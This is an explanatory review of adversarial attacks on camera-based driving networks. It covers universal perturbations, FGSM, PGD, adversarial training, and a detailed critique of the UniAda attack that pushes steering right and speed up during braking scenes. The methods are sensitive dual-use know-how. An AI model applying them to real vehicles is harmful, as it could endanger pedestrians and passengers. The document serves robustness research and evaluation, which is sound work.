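# Adversarial robustness of multi-task driving systems to universal perturbations

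## Driving networks with several outputs and perturbations that work on many images

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay correct when someone deliberately alters its input to cause errors. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which produce one label per picture. A camera-based driving system has to estimate the positions and distances of other vehicles and the extent of the road surface from each frame, and some designs also output a steering angle and a speed. These computations overlap, so engineers often use a single neural network with several outputs for them all.

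Having several outputs changes what an attacker can target and what a defender has to protect. An altered image may upset only the distance estimate, or it may upset the detected objects as well. Some alterations work on only one frame, but a *universal perturbation* is a single fixed change that causes errors on most of the images it is added to. If one such pattern can disturb several outputs together, the attacker computes it once and need not react to the scene. A vehicle that compares its outputs with each other then loses part of the benefit of having several.

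### The networks under attack

A multi-task perception network has a *shared encoder*, a stack of layers that turns the image into numerical features, and several *task heads*, smaller networks that each turn those features into one output. *OmniDet* (Ravi Kumar, Yogamani and colleagues, 2021) presents a network of this kind for the fisheye cameras around a car. Its six tasks are depth estimation, visual odometry (the camera's own movement), semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel), motion segmentation (moving or static, for every pixel), object detection, and detection of dirt on the lens. For dirt detection, the team also tried training the encoder on the other five tasks, freezing it, and training only a new head on top. This was as accurate as joint training, which suggests that the shared features are general.

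Tasks share an encoder mainly to save computing resources. In *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues (2025) cite a network that finds objects, drivable area and lane lines with 4.43 million parameters, compared with 9.68 million for three separate networks. They also warn of negative transfer, the loss of accuracy that occurs when unrelated tasks share features. Any change to the image that alters the shared encoder's features reaches every head, but the heads weight those features differently, so how much each output changes has to be measured. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) attacked four heads of a network derived from OmniDet, one at a time, and left joint attacks on several tasks to future work.

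A direct control network has no such intermediate outputs. It maps the camera image straight to driving commands, an idea that goes back to ALVINN, a three-layer network from the late 1980s that turned road images into steering. A network trained to copy human drivers faces an ambiguity at every junction, because the same view can call for a left or a right turn. Conditional imitation learning removes this ambiguity by adding the navigation instruction to the input. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked three networks that output a steering angle and an acceleration, using one perturbation aimed at both outputs. When such a network fails, an engineer has little to inspect, because it outputs only two numbers per frame.

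*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presents UniAD, a single network that contains a whole driving stack. An encoder merges images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid of features. A tracking module detects other road users in that grid and follows them from frame to frame, while a mapping module marks lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area. A motion module uses both outputs to forecast several possible trajectories for each road user, and an occupancy module predicts which grid cells will be occupied at each upcoming time step. The planner combines the network's internal representation of the car itself with a command (left, right or straight on) to produce a series of waypoints.

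An optimiser, which runs only when the network is in use, then adjusts the waypoints. It penalises both distance from the original plan and closeness to cells that the occupancy module has marked as full, so it acts as a collision check on the planner. But the occupancy forecast and the plan both draw on the same bird's-eye features, so a perturbation that removes a pedestrian from those features could in principle hide the pedestrian from both the planner and the check.

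People call both UniAD and the direct control network "end-to-end". In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace how the term widened from camera-to-steering regression to structured systems like UniAD, and then to planners built around learned world models or language models. They call a system end-to-end when its learned parts serve a final driving action or plan, however much intermediate structure it has. Wang and colleagues add that modular pipelines, which build perception, prediction, planning and control separately, are still dominant.

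### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an input x in order to change the model's output. For a classifier m, the attacker looks for a different label under a limit on the size of the change:

m(x + δ) ≠ m(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Steering angles, speeds and distances are numbers, and almost any change to an image will move a number a little. For regression outputs like these, Zhang and colleagues state the aim as a maximisation:

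maximise |m(x + δ) − m(x)| over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack then counts as a success if the difference exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. A success rate for steering means little without that threshold. Both formulas compare the model's output with its own output on the clean image, not with the ground truth. A large shift is usually an error, but it may improve the prediction if the clean one was already wrong.

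The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. Most authors measure it with the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 10 lets each value rise or fall by at most 10. Some papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, where the same budget is about 0.04. Others use the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, ‖δ‖₂. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used both norms, allowing 10 in the maximum norm and 2,000 in the Euclidean norm, for images whose average norms were about 250 and 50,000 respectively. Budgets from two papers can be compared only if they use the same norm and the same pixel scale.

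Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's design and parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no gradients. Sobh and colleagues estimated them by feeding many slightly noisy copies of an image through the network and moving towards the copies that did the most damage. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target. White-box access is unrealistic for most attackers, but white-box attacks are the more demanding test of a model, since a black-box attack may do little damage only because its search was poor.

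With gradients in hand, the attacker can find out for every pixel value which direction of change would raise the model's loss L, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one full-sized step in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct output. Every pixel value moves by the whole of ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

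xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here Π is a projection that returns any step outside the budget around the original image to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliable this search is by restarting it from 100,000 random points within the budget for five example images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small images of digits and objects, and they acknowledge that isolated perturbations with much higher loss may exist. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still treat PGD as the working standard among gradient attacks.

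### One pattern for many images

Both formulas above produce an *image-specific perturbation*, because the gradient depends on x, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each video frame. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether one pattern could work on nearly all images. They defined a universal perturbation as a pattern δ that stays within the budget and reaches a chosen fooling rate. This means that for an image x drawn at random from a collection X, the probability that m(x + δ) differs from m(x) is at least that rate.

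They computed such patterns from 10,000 training photographs for six image classifiers and tested them on 50,000 photographs not used in the computation. With a maximum change of 10 per pixel value, the patterns changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. Even a pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled one of the networks on more than 30% of unseen images. Researchers still use the definition and the test on unseen images, although these classifiers are long obsolete.

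For a regression output, the condition is a shift in the prediction instead of a label change, so |m(x + δ) − m(x)| must exceed the threshold for most x in X. Zhang and colleagues take X to be one driving record, for example a clip in which a car stops for a jaywalking pedestrian. It is much easier to find a pattern that works on most frames of one clip than one that works on 50,000 unrelated photographs, but researchers call both "universal".

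"Universal" can also refer to perturbations that work across networks as well as images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their patterns "doubly universal" because they work across both. Their pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, while the one computed on GoogLeNet fooled the other five on only 39.2% to 46.2%. These are separate properties, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) uses the term only for images. Mądry and colleagues use it in a third sense when they call PGD a "universal" adversary, meaning that it stands in for all gradient-based attacks. It is clearer to keep "universal" for images and to speak of transfer when a perturbation works on another model.

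A *single-task attack* optimises the perturbation against one output, and any damage to the other outputs is a *cross-task effect*. A *joint attack* optimises one perturbation against several outputs together. Either attack can use an image-specific perturbation or a universal one, so a universal perturbation may target only steering.

### A linear example

Why should a reusable pattern exist at all? Consider an "image" of three pixels and a network with two linear outputs. Steering is the sum of the pixel values with weights (3, 1, −2), and speed is their sum with weights (1, −2, −1). If an attacker adds δ to the image x, a linear output with weights w becomes

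w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ.

The term w · δ does not depend on the image x, so the perturbation δ changes a linear network's output by the same amount for every image, as long as no pixel value reaches the end of its range. Every perturbation of a linear network is therefore universal.

To increase the steering output as much as possible while changing each pixel by at most ε, the attacker adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative one. The steering weights are (3, 1, −2), so the pattern is (+ε, +ε, −ε) and steering increases by (3 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε. The same pattern changes speed, whose weights are (1, −2, −1), by (1 − 2 + 1)ε = 0. To attack both outputs, the attacker adds the two sets of weights, which gives (4, −1, −3), and uses the signs of the sum for the pattern (+ε, −ε, −ε). Steering then increases by (3 − 1 + 2)ε = 4ε and speed by (1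 + 2 + 1)ε = 4ε.

| Aim | Pattern | Shift in steering | Shift in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering up | (+ε, +ε, −ε) | 6ε | 0 |
| Speed up | (+ε, −ε, −ε) | 4ε | 4ε |
| Both up, equal weight | (+ε, −ε, −ε) | 4ε | 4ε |
| Steering up, speed down, speed weighted 2.5 times | (+ε, +ε, +ε) | 2ε | −2ε |

The joint attack shifts steering by a third less than an attack on steering alone. All of that loss comes from the middle pixel, the only one whose two weights have opposite signs, so raising it increases the steering shift but reduces the speed shift. The joint attack shifts speed as much as an attack on speed alone, because the same pattern is best for both. The loss from a joint attack therefore depends on how well the outputs' weights agree in sign, and it can differ between tasks.

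It also depends on the direction the attacker wants. If the aim is to turn the wheel further while reducing speed, the best pattern with equal weights is again (+ε, +ε, −ε), which leaves speed unchanged. Speed falls only if the attacker gives it more weight, and steering then moves by just 2ε. The weighting is therefore part of the attack's design, and a poor choice can make a network look more robust than it is.

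Goodfellow and colleagues based their general explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. The largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. They also observed that one pattern usually cannot align with the weights of every class in a classifier with several classes, which is the same conflict as in the middle pixel.

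In the linear case, classification is slightly harder to attack than steering. A pattern that pushes every image towards "truck" does not change the label of images already classified as trucks, and other images may be too far from the decision boundary to cross it. Steering is a continuous output, so a perturbation can shift the prediction for every image.

Real networks are not linear, so the example is only a rough guide to how they behave. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumed that a deep network behaves almost linearly near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with measurements showing that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does. The gradient therefore changes along that path, and it certainly changes between scenes.

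A single perturbation can work on many images only if the harmful directions for those images overlap, which is a weaker condition than linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on one of their classifiers by computing, for many images, the smallest change that altered the label. These changes lay mostly within a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same length and 85% for the optimised universal perturbation. Only experiments on multi-output networks can show whether the shared directions for steering also overlap with those for speed, or those for depth with those for detection.

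### Training against the worst case

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*: during training, the developer generates perturbed inputs against the current model and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which developers usually approximate with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the minimised worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted perturbation does much harm on the training distribution, however an attacker finds it. In practice, the loss does not get close to zero on hard tasks. The best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their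 strongest attacks, and it needed a larger network than ordinary training does. Researchers have since applied the same scheme to full driving stacks such as UniAD.

The formula also covers universal perturbations. An attacker who may choose a new δ for every image can choose the same one each time, so a universal perturbation can never cause a higher average loss than the best image-specific ones. A network with a low worst-case loss therefore also resists universal perturbations of the same size. A network that resists universal perturbations may still be vulnerable to image-specific ones, so protecting against universal perturbations alone is a more modest goal. Even that is difficult if the training perturbations are not updated as the model changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on a pool of ten precomputed universal perturbations. A newly computed one still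 fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and after a second round with a new pool the rate was 80.0%.

With several tasks, L has to combine several losses, typically as a weighted sum, and the guarantee then applies to that sum. If depth errors produce much larger gradients than detection errors, the inner step will use most of the budget on depth, and the network will get little training against attacks on detection.

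### When one task fails and when all of them do

A perturbation can move several outputs by different amounts, so an experiment needs a threshold for each task and a rule for how many outputs must pass theirs. The attack succeeds on an image under an *any-task* criterion if at least one output shifts past its threshold, and under an *every-task* criterion only if all of them do.

The two criteria can rank the same attacks differently. In the linear example, if either output fails when it shifts by more than 5ε, the steering-only pattern succeeds under the any-task criterion because it shifts steering by 6ε, while the joint pattern makes neither output fail. If the threshold is 3ε, the joint pattern makes both outputs fail, while the steering-only pattern still leaves speed unchanged. A paper that reports a joint attack as "stronger" has to specify which criterion it uses.

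Separate success rates for each task also do not show how often the tasks fail together. If an attack shifts depth past its threshold on 60% of images and detection past its threshold on 60%, both may fail on anywhere from 20% to 60% of images, depending on how much the failures overlap.

The right criterion depends on how the vehicle uses its outputs. Steering and speed do not correct each other, so a car that steers wrongly at the correct speed still leaves its lane. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe autonomous systems in general as tightly coupled, with perception outputs feeding into planning and control with little human oversight or redundancy. In such a system, one wrong output can be enough to cause a failure, so the any-task criterion is the right one.

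Ravi Kumar and colleagues chose the tasks in OmniDet partly so that some could compensate for the failures of others. A labelled training set cannot contain every object that may appear on a road, so they added depth and motion, which can reveal an obstacle that the object detector does not recognise. If an attack erases a pedestrian from the detector's output, the motion head may still mark a moving region there, and the depth head may still detect a surface a few metres away. If the vehicle brakes whenever any of the three indicates an obstacle, the attacker has to suppress all three on the same frames. The any-task success rate then greatly overstates the danger, and the every-task rate is the relevant figure. That rate may be far higher than the product of the separate rates, because the three heads share an encoder and their failures need not be independent. If the vehicle instead raises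 an alarm when its outputs disagree, the attacker must also make the false outputs consistent with one another.

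## UniAda: one perturbation aimed at steering and speed

Most early attacks on direct control networks targeted the steering angle and ignored speed. With UniAda, Zhang and colleagues tested whether one fixed pattern could push both outputs in chosen directions throughout a driving clip. Their paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 2024, and an open copy of the manuscript followed in April 2026, so the results describe an older generation of driving networks. They are still worth examining because readers can check the main conclusions against the published tables, and one does not hold as stated.

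### A loss for each output

UniAda is a white-box attack that searches for its pattern by gradient descent. For each output i and each frame x, it uses the loss

Lᵢ(x, δ) = (1/β) · exp( −dᵢ · [mᵢ(x + δ) − mᵢ(x)] / β ).

The difference in square brackets is the shift in the output caused by the pattern δ. The attacker sets dᵢ to +1 to raise the output or to −1 to lower it, and the constant β controls how sharply the loss changes with the shift. A pattern with no effect has a loss of 1/β. The loss falls towards zero as the output moves in the chosen direction, and grows faster and faster as it moves the wrong way.

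The exponential suits a pattern that has to work on many frames because it concentrates the search on frames that the pattern does not yet mislead. Suppose β is 1 and the pattern has shifted the output by one unit in the chosen direction on the first frame, not at all on the second, and by one unit in the wrong direction on the third. The losses are then 0.37, 1 and 2.72. An exponential is steepest where it is largest, so a small shift in the chosen direction on the third frame lowers the total about seven times as much as the same shift on the first. If the loss were the average shift, the same shift would count equally on every frame. The strength of the effect in practice depends on β and the units of the output.

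To attack both outputs on every frame of a clip, the search minimises a weighted sum:

minimise over δ: Σₙ [ aₛ · Lₛ(xₙ, δ) + aᵥ · Lᵥ(xₙ, δ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here s stands for steering, v for speed and n for the frame, and the weights aₛ and aᵥ add up to 1. The second output is an acceleration command between 0 and 1, which Zhang and colleagues converted to km/h. Their speed figures describe changes in that command, not in the speed of a real or simulated car.

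### Weights that change during the search

In the linear example above, the choice of weights determined whether speed fell at all. UniAda adjusts the weights during the search, using a rule that Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) devised in *GradNorm* for training multi-task networks. During such training, a task whose loss produces large gradients can dominate the shared layers. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial tasks that were alike except that the outputs of one were 100 times larger. With equal weights, the task with larger outputs kept the network from learning the other.

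GradNorm measures how large a gradient each weighted loss produces in the last shared layer, sets a target size for each task's gradient, and adjusts the loss weights to bring the gradients closer to those targets. On photographs of rooms, it reduced the depth error to 0.925 metres, from 0.944 with equal weights, and improved segmentation and estimates of surface direction. A network trained only to estimate surface direction was still slightly better at that task.

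UniAda applies the rule to the gradient with respect to the image, because the attacker is changing pixels and leaves the network's parameters alone. For each output, it computes the average length Nᵢ of the gradient of aᵢLᵢ over a small batch of frames. It also divides the current loss by the loss at the start of the search. Dividing that ratio by its average over the outputs gives a relative loss ratio qᵢ. If qᵢ is above 1, output i has moved less than the other one, judged by its loss. The rule then changes aᵢ to reduce the gap

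| Nᵢ − N̄ · qᵢ^γ |,

where N̄ is the average of the gradient lengths and N̄ · qᵢ^γ is the target. The exponent γ determines how strongly a lagging output gains influence. With γ = 0, the rule would simply make the two gradients equally long.

Suppose the gradient lengths are 2 for steering and 6 for speed, and the relative loss ratios are 1.5 for steering and 0.5 for speed. The average gradient length is 4, so with γ = 1 the target lengths are 4 × 1.5 = 6 for steering and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for speed. The steering gradient is shorter than its target and the speed gradient is longer, so the steering weight rises and the speed weight falls.

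The derivative of the gap determines how much each weight changes. If both weights are 0.5, the unweighted gradients have lengths 4 for steering and 12 for speed. Chen and colleagues treat the target as a constant when they differentiate, since the weights could otherwise drift towards zero. The derivative is then −4 for steering and +12 for speed. With a step size of 0.01, chosen here for illustration, the weights become 0.54 and 0.38, or about 0.59 and 0.41 after rescaling to add up to 1. If the loss ratios and unweighted gradients stayed the same, the weights would settle at 0.9 and 0.1, where the gradient lengths of 3.6 and 1.2 are exactly 1.5 and 0.5 times their average. In a real search, the loss ratios and gradients change at every step. Zhang and colleagues used an exponent much larger than 1, so even a modest lag moves the targets far apart. They skip any update that would make a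 weight negative, because a negative weight would push the search away from the attacker's goal.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the steering and speed weights for one clip in which the car stops behind a black car. Both weights started at 0.5. The speed error rose quickly while the steering error hardly changed, and the rule shifted weight to steering, whose error then grew. The weights levelled off after roughly 600 steps, with most of the weight on steering, but the speed error kept rising. They take this as a sign that some features of the pattern disturb both outputs.

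The analogy with training is imperfect. During training, a high loss ratio means that the network has yet to learn a task, but during an attack it may mean either that the search has neglected an output or that the output is hard to shift. The rule cannot tell which, so if one output is robust, the rule will give it more and more weight and may waste effort that could have shifted the other.

### Fourteen clips, three networks and five comparison attacks

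The experiments used 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames each, 436 frames in total. Seven came from Carla100, a set of recordings from the driving simulator Carla, and the other seven from real drives. UniAda computed a separate pattern for each clip, always with the target of steering right and accelerating.

In six of the seven simulated clips, the car is stopping for a pedestrian, a red light or a vehicle ahead. These are dangerous moments to accelerate, but they also favour the attack, because a braking network's acceleration output is presumably near the bottom of its range and has plenty of room to rise. The choice of direction may matter for steering as well. In *DeepManeuver*, von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) tested three attacks in simulation. Each forced a car off a straight road to the right in at least 88% of runs, but to the left in no more than about 30%. They suspected that the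 cause was the network's training data, which contained more right turns than left. Testing only one combination of steering and speed directions therefore gives an incomplete picture of how robust a network is.

Two of the three target networks, CILR and CILRS, learned by conditional imitation in Carla. They share most of their design, but CILRS has an extra head that predicts the car's speed. Zhang and colleagues tested both on the simulated clips with ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. On the real clips, they tested MotionTransformer with ε = 5. This network combines the camera image with optical flow, a map of how each part of the image moves between frames.

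*UniAda* compares its attack with five others, all given the same budgets and adapted to change the whole image. Two come from work on roadside billboards and target only steering. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) optimises one billboard image to mislead a steering network in every frame as a car passes it. *DeepManeuver* recomputes the billboard image as a simulated car moves, so that it still works after the car leaves its original path. FGSM and Perturbation Attack compute a new change for every frame and target steering and speed with equal weights. The fifth attack, UniEqual, is UniAda with its weights fixed at one half each.

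The two scores extend those in DeepBillboard. The mean error is the average shift in the chosen direction:

MEᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ dᵢ · [mᵢ(xₙ + δ) − mᵢ(xₙ)].

The success rate is the share of frames on which that shift exceeds a threshold tᵢ:

SRᵢ = (1/N) · (number of frames n with dᵢ · [mᵢ(xₙ + δ) − mᵢ(xₙ)] > tᵢ).

Both scores are signed, so a shift to the left lowers the mean error when the attacker wanted the car to turn right. This puts DeepBillboard at a disadvantage because, according to Zhang and colleagues, its updates depend on the size of the steering error, not its direction.

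The steering thresholds are 3.5°, 14°, 21° and 28°. Zhou and colleagues estimate how far a steering error takes a car off its path by multiplying the distance travelled between two decisions by the sine of the angle error. At 40 miles per hour (about 64 km/h) with a decision every 0.2 seconds, an error of 16.24° takes the car one metre off its path. By the same formula, an error of 3.5° takes it about 22 centimetres off. The estimate is crude because it treats a steering error as an immediate change of heading, but it shows that an error at the lowest threshold has a small effect unless it persists.

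### How far the outputs moved

The table gives the mean errors, averaged over seven clips for each network. Steering is in degrees and speed in km/h.

| Attack | CILRS steering | CILRS speed | CILR steering | CILR speed | MotionTransformer steering | MotionTransformer speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2 | 22.3 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 3.54 | 11.0 |
| UniEqual | 22.2 | 21.9 | 22.6 | 17.4 | 3.08 | 1.13 |
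| DeepManeuver | 22.6 | – | 17.0 | – | 0.61 | – |
| DeepBillboard | 20.1 | – | 15.9 | – | 1.13 | – |
| Perturbation Attack | 16.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 2.69 | 1.53 |
| FGSM | 1.00 | 10.8 | 0.71 | 7.44 | 1.10 | −0.41 |

UniAda has the highest average in every column. One of the four older attacks shifted steering further than UniAda in only three of the 21 combinations of clip and network. The effect is large and widespread on the two simulator networks. UniAda moved the steering output of CILRS by more than 14° on 89.5% of frames and by more than 28° on 45.4%, with a pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 2 out of 255.

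MotionTransformer's steering was much more robust, although the perturbation budget was two and a half times as large. Only 33.5% of its frames passed the lowest threshold, a steering change of 3.5°. The average change was 3.54°, but it varied widely between clips. Two clips had means above 7°, and the other five averaged 1.9°. About 5% of frames changed by more than 28°, which contributed at least 1.5° of the overall average. The model's speed output was easier to shift. It changed by more than 4.6 km/h in 83.7% of frames, but by more than 23 km/h in only 2.7%.

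Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack may have had a weak effect on MotionTransformer because they perturbed only the camera image and left the optical flow clean. Optical flow is computed from camera images, so an attacker who altered the camera's output would normally change the flow too, by an amount that nobody measured here. The test also used different clips, which were real rather than simulated. With so many differences, the experiment does not show whether MotionTransformer's design or something else protected it.

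DeepManeuver's poor results on the real clips also need careful interpretation. Its main strength is that it updates the pattern as the car responds, but the car in a recording cannot respond. The comparison shows only that UniAda is better suited to disturbing recorded frames.

### What the adaptive weights add

UniAda and UniEqual differ only in the weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the adaptive rule. On CILRS, the rule added 7.0° to the mean steering error and 0.4 km/h to the speed error. More than four-fifths of the increase in steering error came from three of the seven clips, in which the car stops behind another vehicle. On the clip with a grey car, for example, the steering error rose from 7.1° to 23.7°. On the pedestrian and red-light clips, where equal weights already produced steering errors of about 40°, the error rose by less than 1°.

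The rule made the biggest difference to MotionTransformer's speed output, raising the mean error from 1.13 to 11.0 km/h. A search aimed at speed alone reached 9.82 km/h on the same clips, so the output was vulnerable even without the rule. Testing with only the equally weighted attack, UniEqual, would have made the output look nearly immune. On three clips, UniEqual even lowered the network's speed command when the aim was to raise it.

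Zhang and colleagues repeated every experiment five times and compared the two attacks with t-tests. UniAda did significantly better at the 5% level in 30 of 42 comparisons of mean error, and UniEqual did so in none. The average speed gain on CILRS was not significant. The repeats used the same clips and differed mainly in the order in which the search visited the frames. The tests therefore indicate that a repeated search would rank the two attacks the same way on these clips, but they provide no evidence about other roads.

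### A joint attack that beat the steering-only attack

Zhang and colleagues compared the joint attack with single-task attacks by running the same algorithm against steering alone and then against speed alone.

| Network and output | Single-task attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS, steering | 23.7° | 29.2° |
| CILRS, speed | 19.5 km/h | 23.0 km/h |
| MotionTransformer, steering | 3.26° | 3.54° |
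| MotionTransformer, speed | 9.82 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

(The CILRS speed figure for the joint attack is 23.0 km/h in this comparison and 22.3 km/h in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.)

The joint attack did better in every row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patterns for steering and speed complement each other, so attacking both outputs strengthens the attack on each.

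The joint attack's larger steering shift on CILRS must come from a shortfall in the steering-only search, not from a property of the network. Both searches cover the same set of patterns, those that change no pixel value by more than ε, so the steering-only search could have found the joint attack's pattern. That pattern produced a mean shift of 29.2°. The steering-only search reached 23.7°, which is at least 5.5°, or nearly a fifth, below the best possible shift. Adding a second objective can never raise the best possible result for the first, and in the linear example it lowered that result by a third.

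This argument has a gap, because the search minimises the exponential loss while the table reports the average shift. A pattern that moves every frame by 24° can have a lower loss than one that moves half the frames by 10° and half by 50°, although the second has the higher average. The steering-only pattern could therefore have the lowest steering loss and still have a lower mean shift than the joint pattern. The final losses would show whether it did, but the paper gives only mean errors for the single-task attacks. The joint pattern moved 89.5% of frames by more than 14°, so its shifts were already fairly even, and this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

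A second comparison in the same paper also suggests weak searches. Perturbation Attack computes a separate change for each frame, with the same budget and equally weighted loss as UniEqual. It could have produced UniEqual's pattern on every frame, yet it shifted CILRS by only 16.6° and 18.9 km/h, compared with 22.2° and 21.9 km/h for UniEqual.

Complementary patterns may still help explain how the searches behaved. A steering-only search can reach a pattern from which no small change strengthens the attack on steering, and a gradient from the speed output might move it to a better region. Step length could also matter, because it depends partly on the size of the gradient, which differs between the losses. Searches with identical settings may therefore not be equally thorough.

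One easy way to test this is to start a steering-only search from the finished joint pattern. The search would begin at 29.2° and could hardly end lower if it kept the best pattern it had seen. UniAda always starts from a blank pattern, but it could also be run from many random ones, as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD to test its reliability.

For measuring robustness, the steering-only search's shortfall matters more than the ranking of the attacks. A developer who ran only that search would report 23.7° as the worst average shift that this budget allows on these clips, underestimating the true worst case by at least 5.5°. The joint attack's 29.2° is also a lower bound, since a better search might find a larger shift. The comparison also doesn't show that an attacker can add a second target without weakening the attack on the first. Testing that would require single-task searches at least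 as thorough as the joint one.

### How often both outputs failed on the same frame

Zhang and colleagues say the attack influences steering and speed simultaneously, but they report a separate success rate for each. As in the earlier example of depth and detection, these rates give only upper and lower bounds on how often both outputs fail together.

Suppose steering passes its threshold on a share p of the frames and speed on a share q. Both can pass on no more than the smaller of the two shares. If p and q add up to more than 100%, they must also overlap by at least the excess:

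max(0, p + q − 100%) ≤ share of frames on which both pass ≤ min(p, q).

For CILRS at the lowest thresholds, p is 96.3% and q is 74.7%. These add up to 171.0%, so both outputs failed on at least 71.0% of frames and at most 74.7%. The table gives the same limits for UniAda's other published rates. The limits also hold for averages over several clips, and rates for individual clips could only narrow them.

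| Thresholds (steering, speed) | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5°, 4.6 km/h | 71.0–74.7% | 58.3–67.8% | 17.2–33.5% |
| 14°, 13.8 km/h | 56.9–67.4% | 36.4–61.1% | 0–12.3% |
| 21°, 23.0 km/h | 38.8–62.3% | 17.9–55.7% | 0–2.7% |
| 28°, 32.2 km/h | 0–45.4% | 0–43.9% | 0% |

At the lowest thresholds, the claim of simultaneous influence holds for the simulator networks, because one pattern shifted both outputs on most frames. The claim is unproven at the highest thresholds. UniAda moved CILRS steering by more than 28° on 45.4% of frames and speed by more than 32.2 km/h on 49.2%, but these could be entirely different frames. It never shifted MotionTransformer's speed by more than the highest threshold, so no joint failure occurred at that level.

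The limits also leave some doubt about the benefit of the adaptive weights. At the lowest thresholds on CILRS, UniEqual's separate rates imply that both outputs failed on between 57.1% and 73.7% of frames. This range overlaps with UniAda's, and the same is true at every other pair of thresholds and on every network. UniAda very probably caused more joint failures, but the published figures do not prove it. A count of the frames on which both outputs exceeded their thresholds would have shown whether it did.

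At the lowest thresholds, UniAda succeeded against CILRS on 96.3% to 100% of frames under the any-task criterion, which suits a direct control network better.

### A shift in the output and a driving error

All of these scores compare the network's predictions on perturbed images with its own predictions on the original images. Zhou and colleagues had used the same reference because some driving datasets lack a recorded steering angle. Carla100 includes the steering and speed controls, so the predictions on the simulated clips could have been compared with the recorded driving.

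How much this matters depends on how accurate each network is without an attack. Zhang and colleagues report each network's mean squared error on ordinary validation images, with steering in radians. The square roots of these values give typical steering errors of about 0.8° for CILRS and 2.6° for MotionTransformer. UniAda's 29.2° on CILRS is far outside the normal range of error, while its 3.54° on MotionTransformer is only slightly larger than that network's typical error.

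CILRS's typical speed error is about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale. The published speed thresholds are all multiples of 4.6 km/h, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues took the full scale to be about 46 km/h. If so, the typical error is around 8.5 km/h, almost twice the lowest threshold, so a frame can count as a success even when the attack moves the output by less than that error. The higher thresholds are better evidence of harm because they are well above the estimated error. The attack moved CILRS's speed output past the 23 km/h threshold on 62.3% of frames.

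These tests are also offline, using recordings in which the next frame is the same whatever the network commands, so the scores cannot show whether a car would have left its lane or recovered. Von Stein and colleagues call this kind of test an ideal case for the attack, because the car never leaves the path on which the attacker collected the images.

### Testing on the frames used for the search

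UniAda's most serious limitation is that it optimises a "universal" pattern on the frames of one clip and then scores it on those same frames, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested theirs on unseen photographs. The optimisation can adjust every colour value of every pixel separately, and the pattern has to work on as few as 15 frames, most of which look very much like their neighbours. A good score therefore shows that one pattern can fit a short stretch of road, but UniAda does not test whether the same pattern would work at the next junction or on the same road in the rain.

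A proper test would compute the pattern on some clips and score it on others. Holding back every second frame would do little, because the frames on either side are almost identical. Even the seven simulated clips would allow a small version of the test, which would compute the pattern on six clips and score it on the seventh, repeating this for each clip in turn. If the mean error on the unseen clip stayed near 29°, the pattern would be universal in the original sense, but if it fell to a few degrees, UniAda would be better described as an attack on a known scene.

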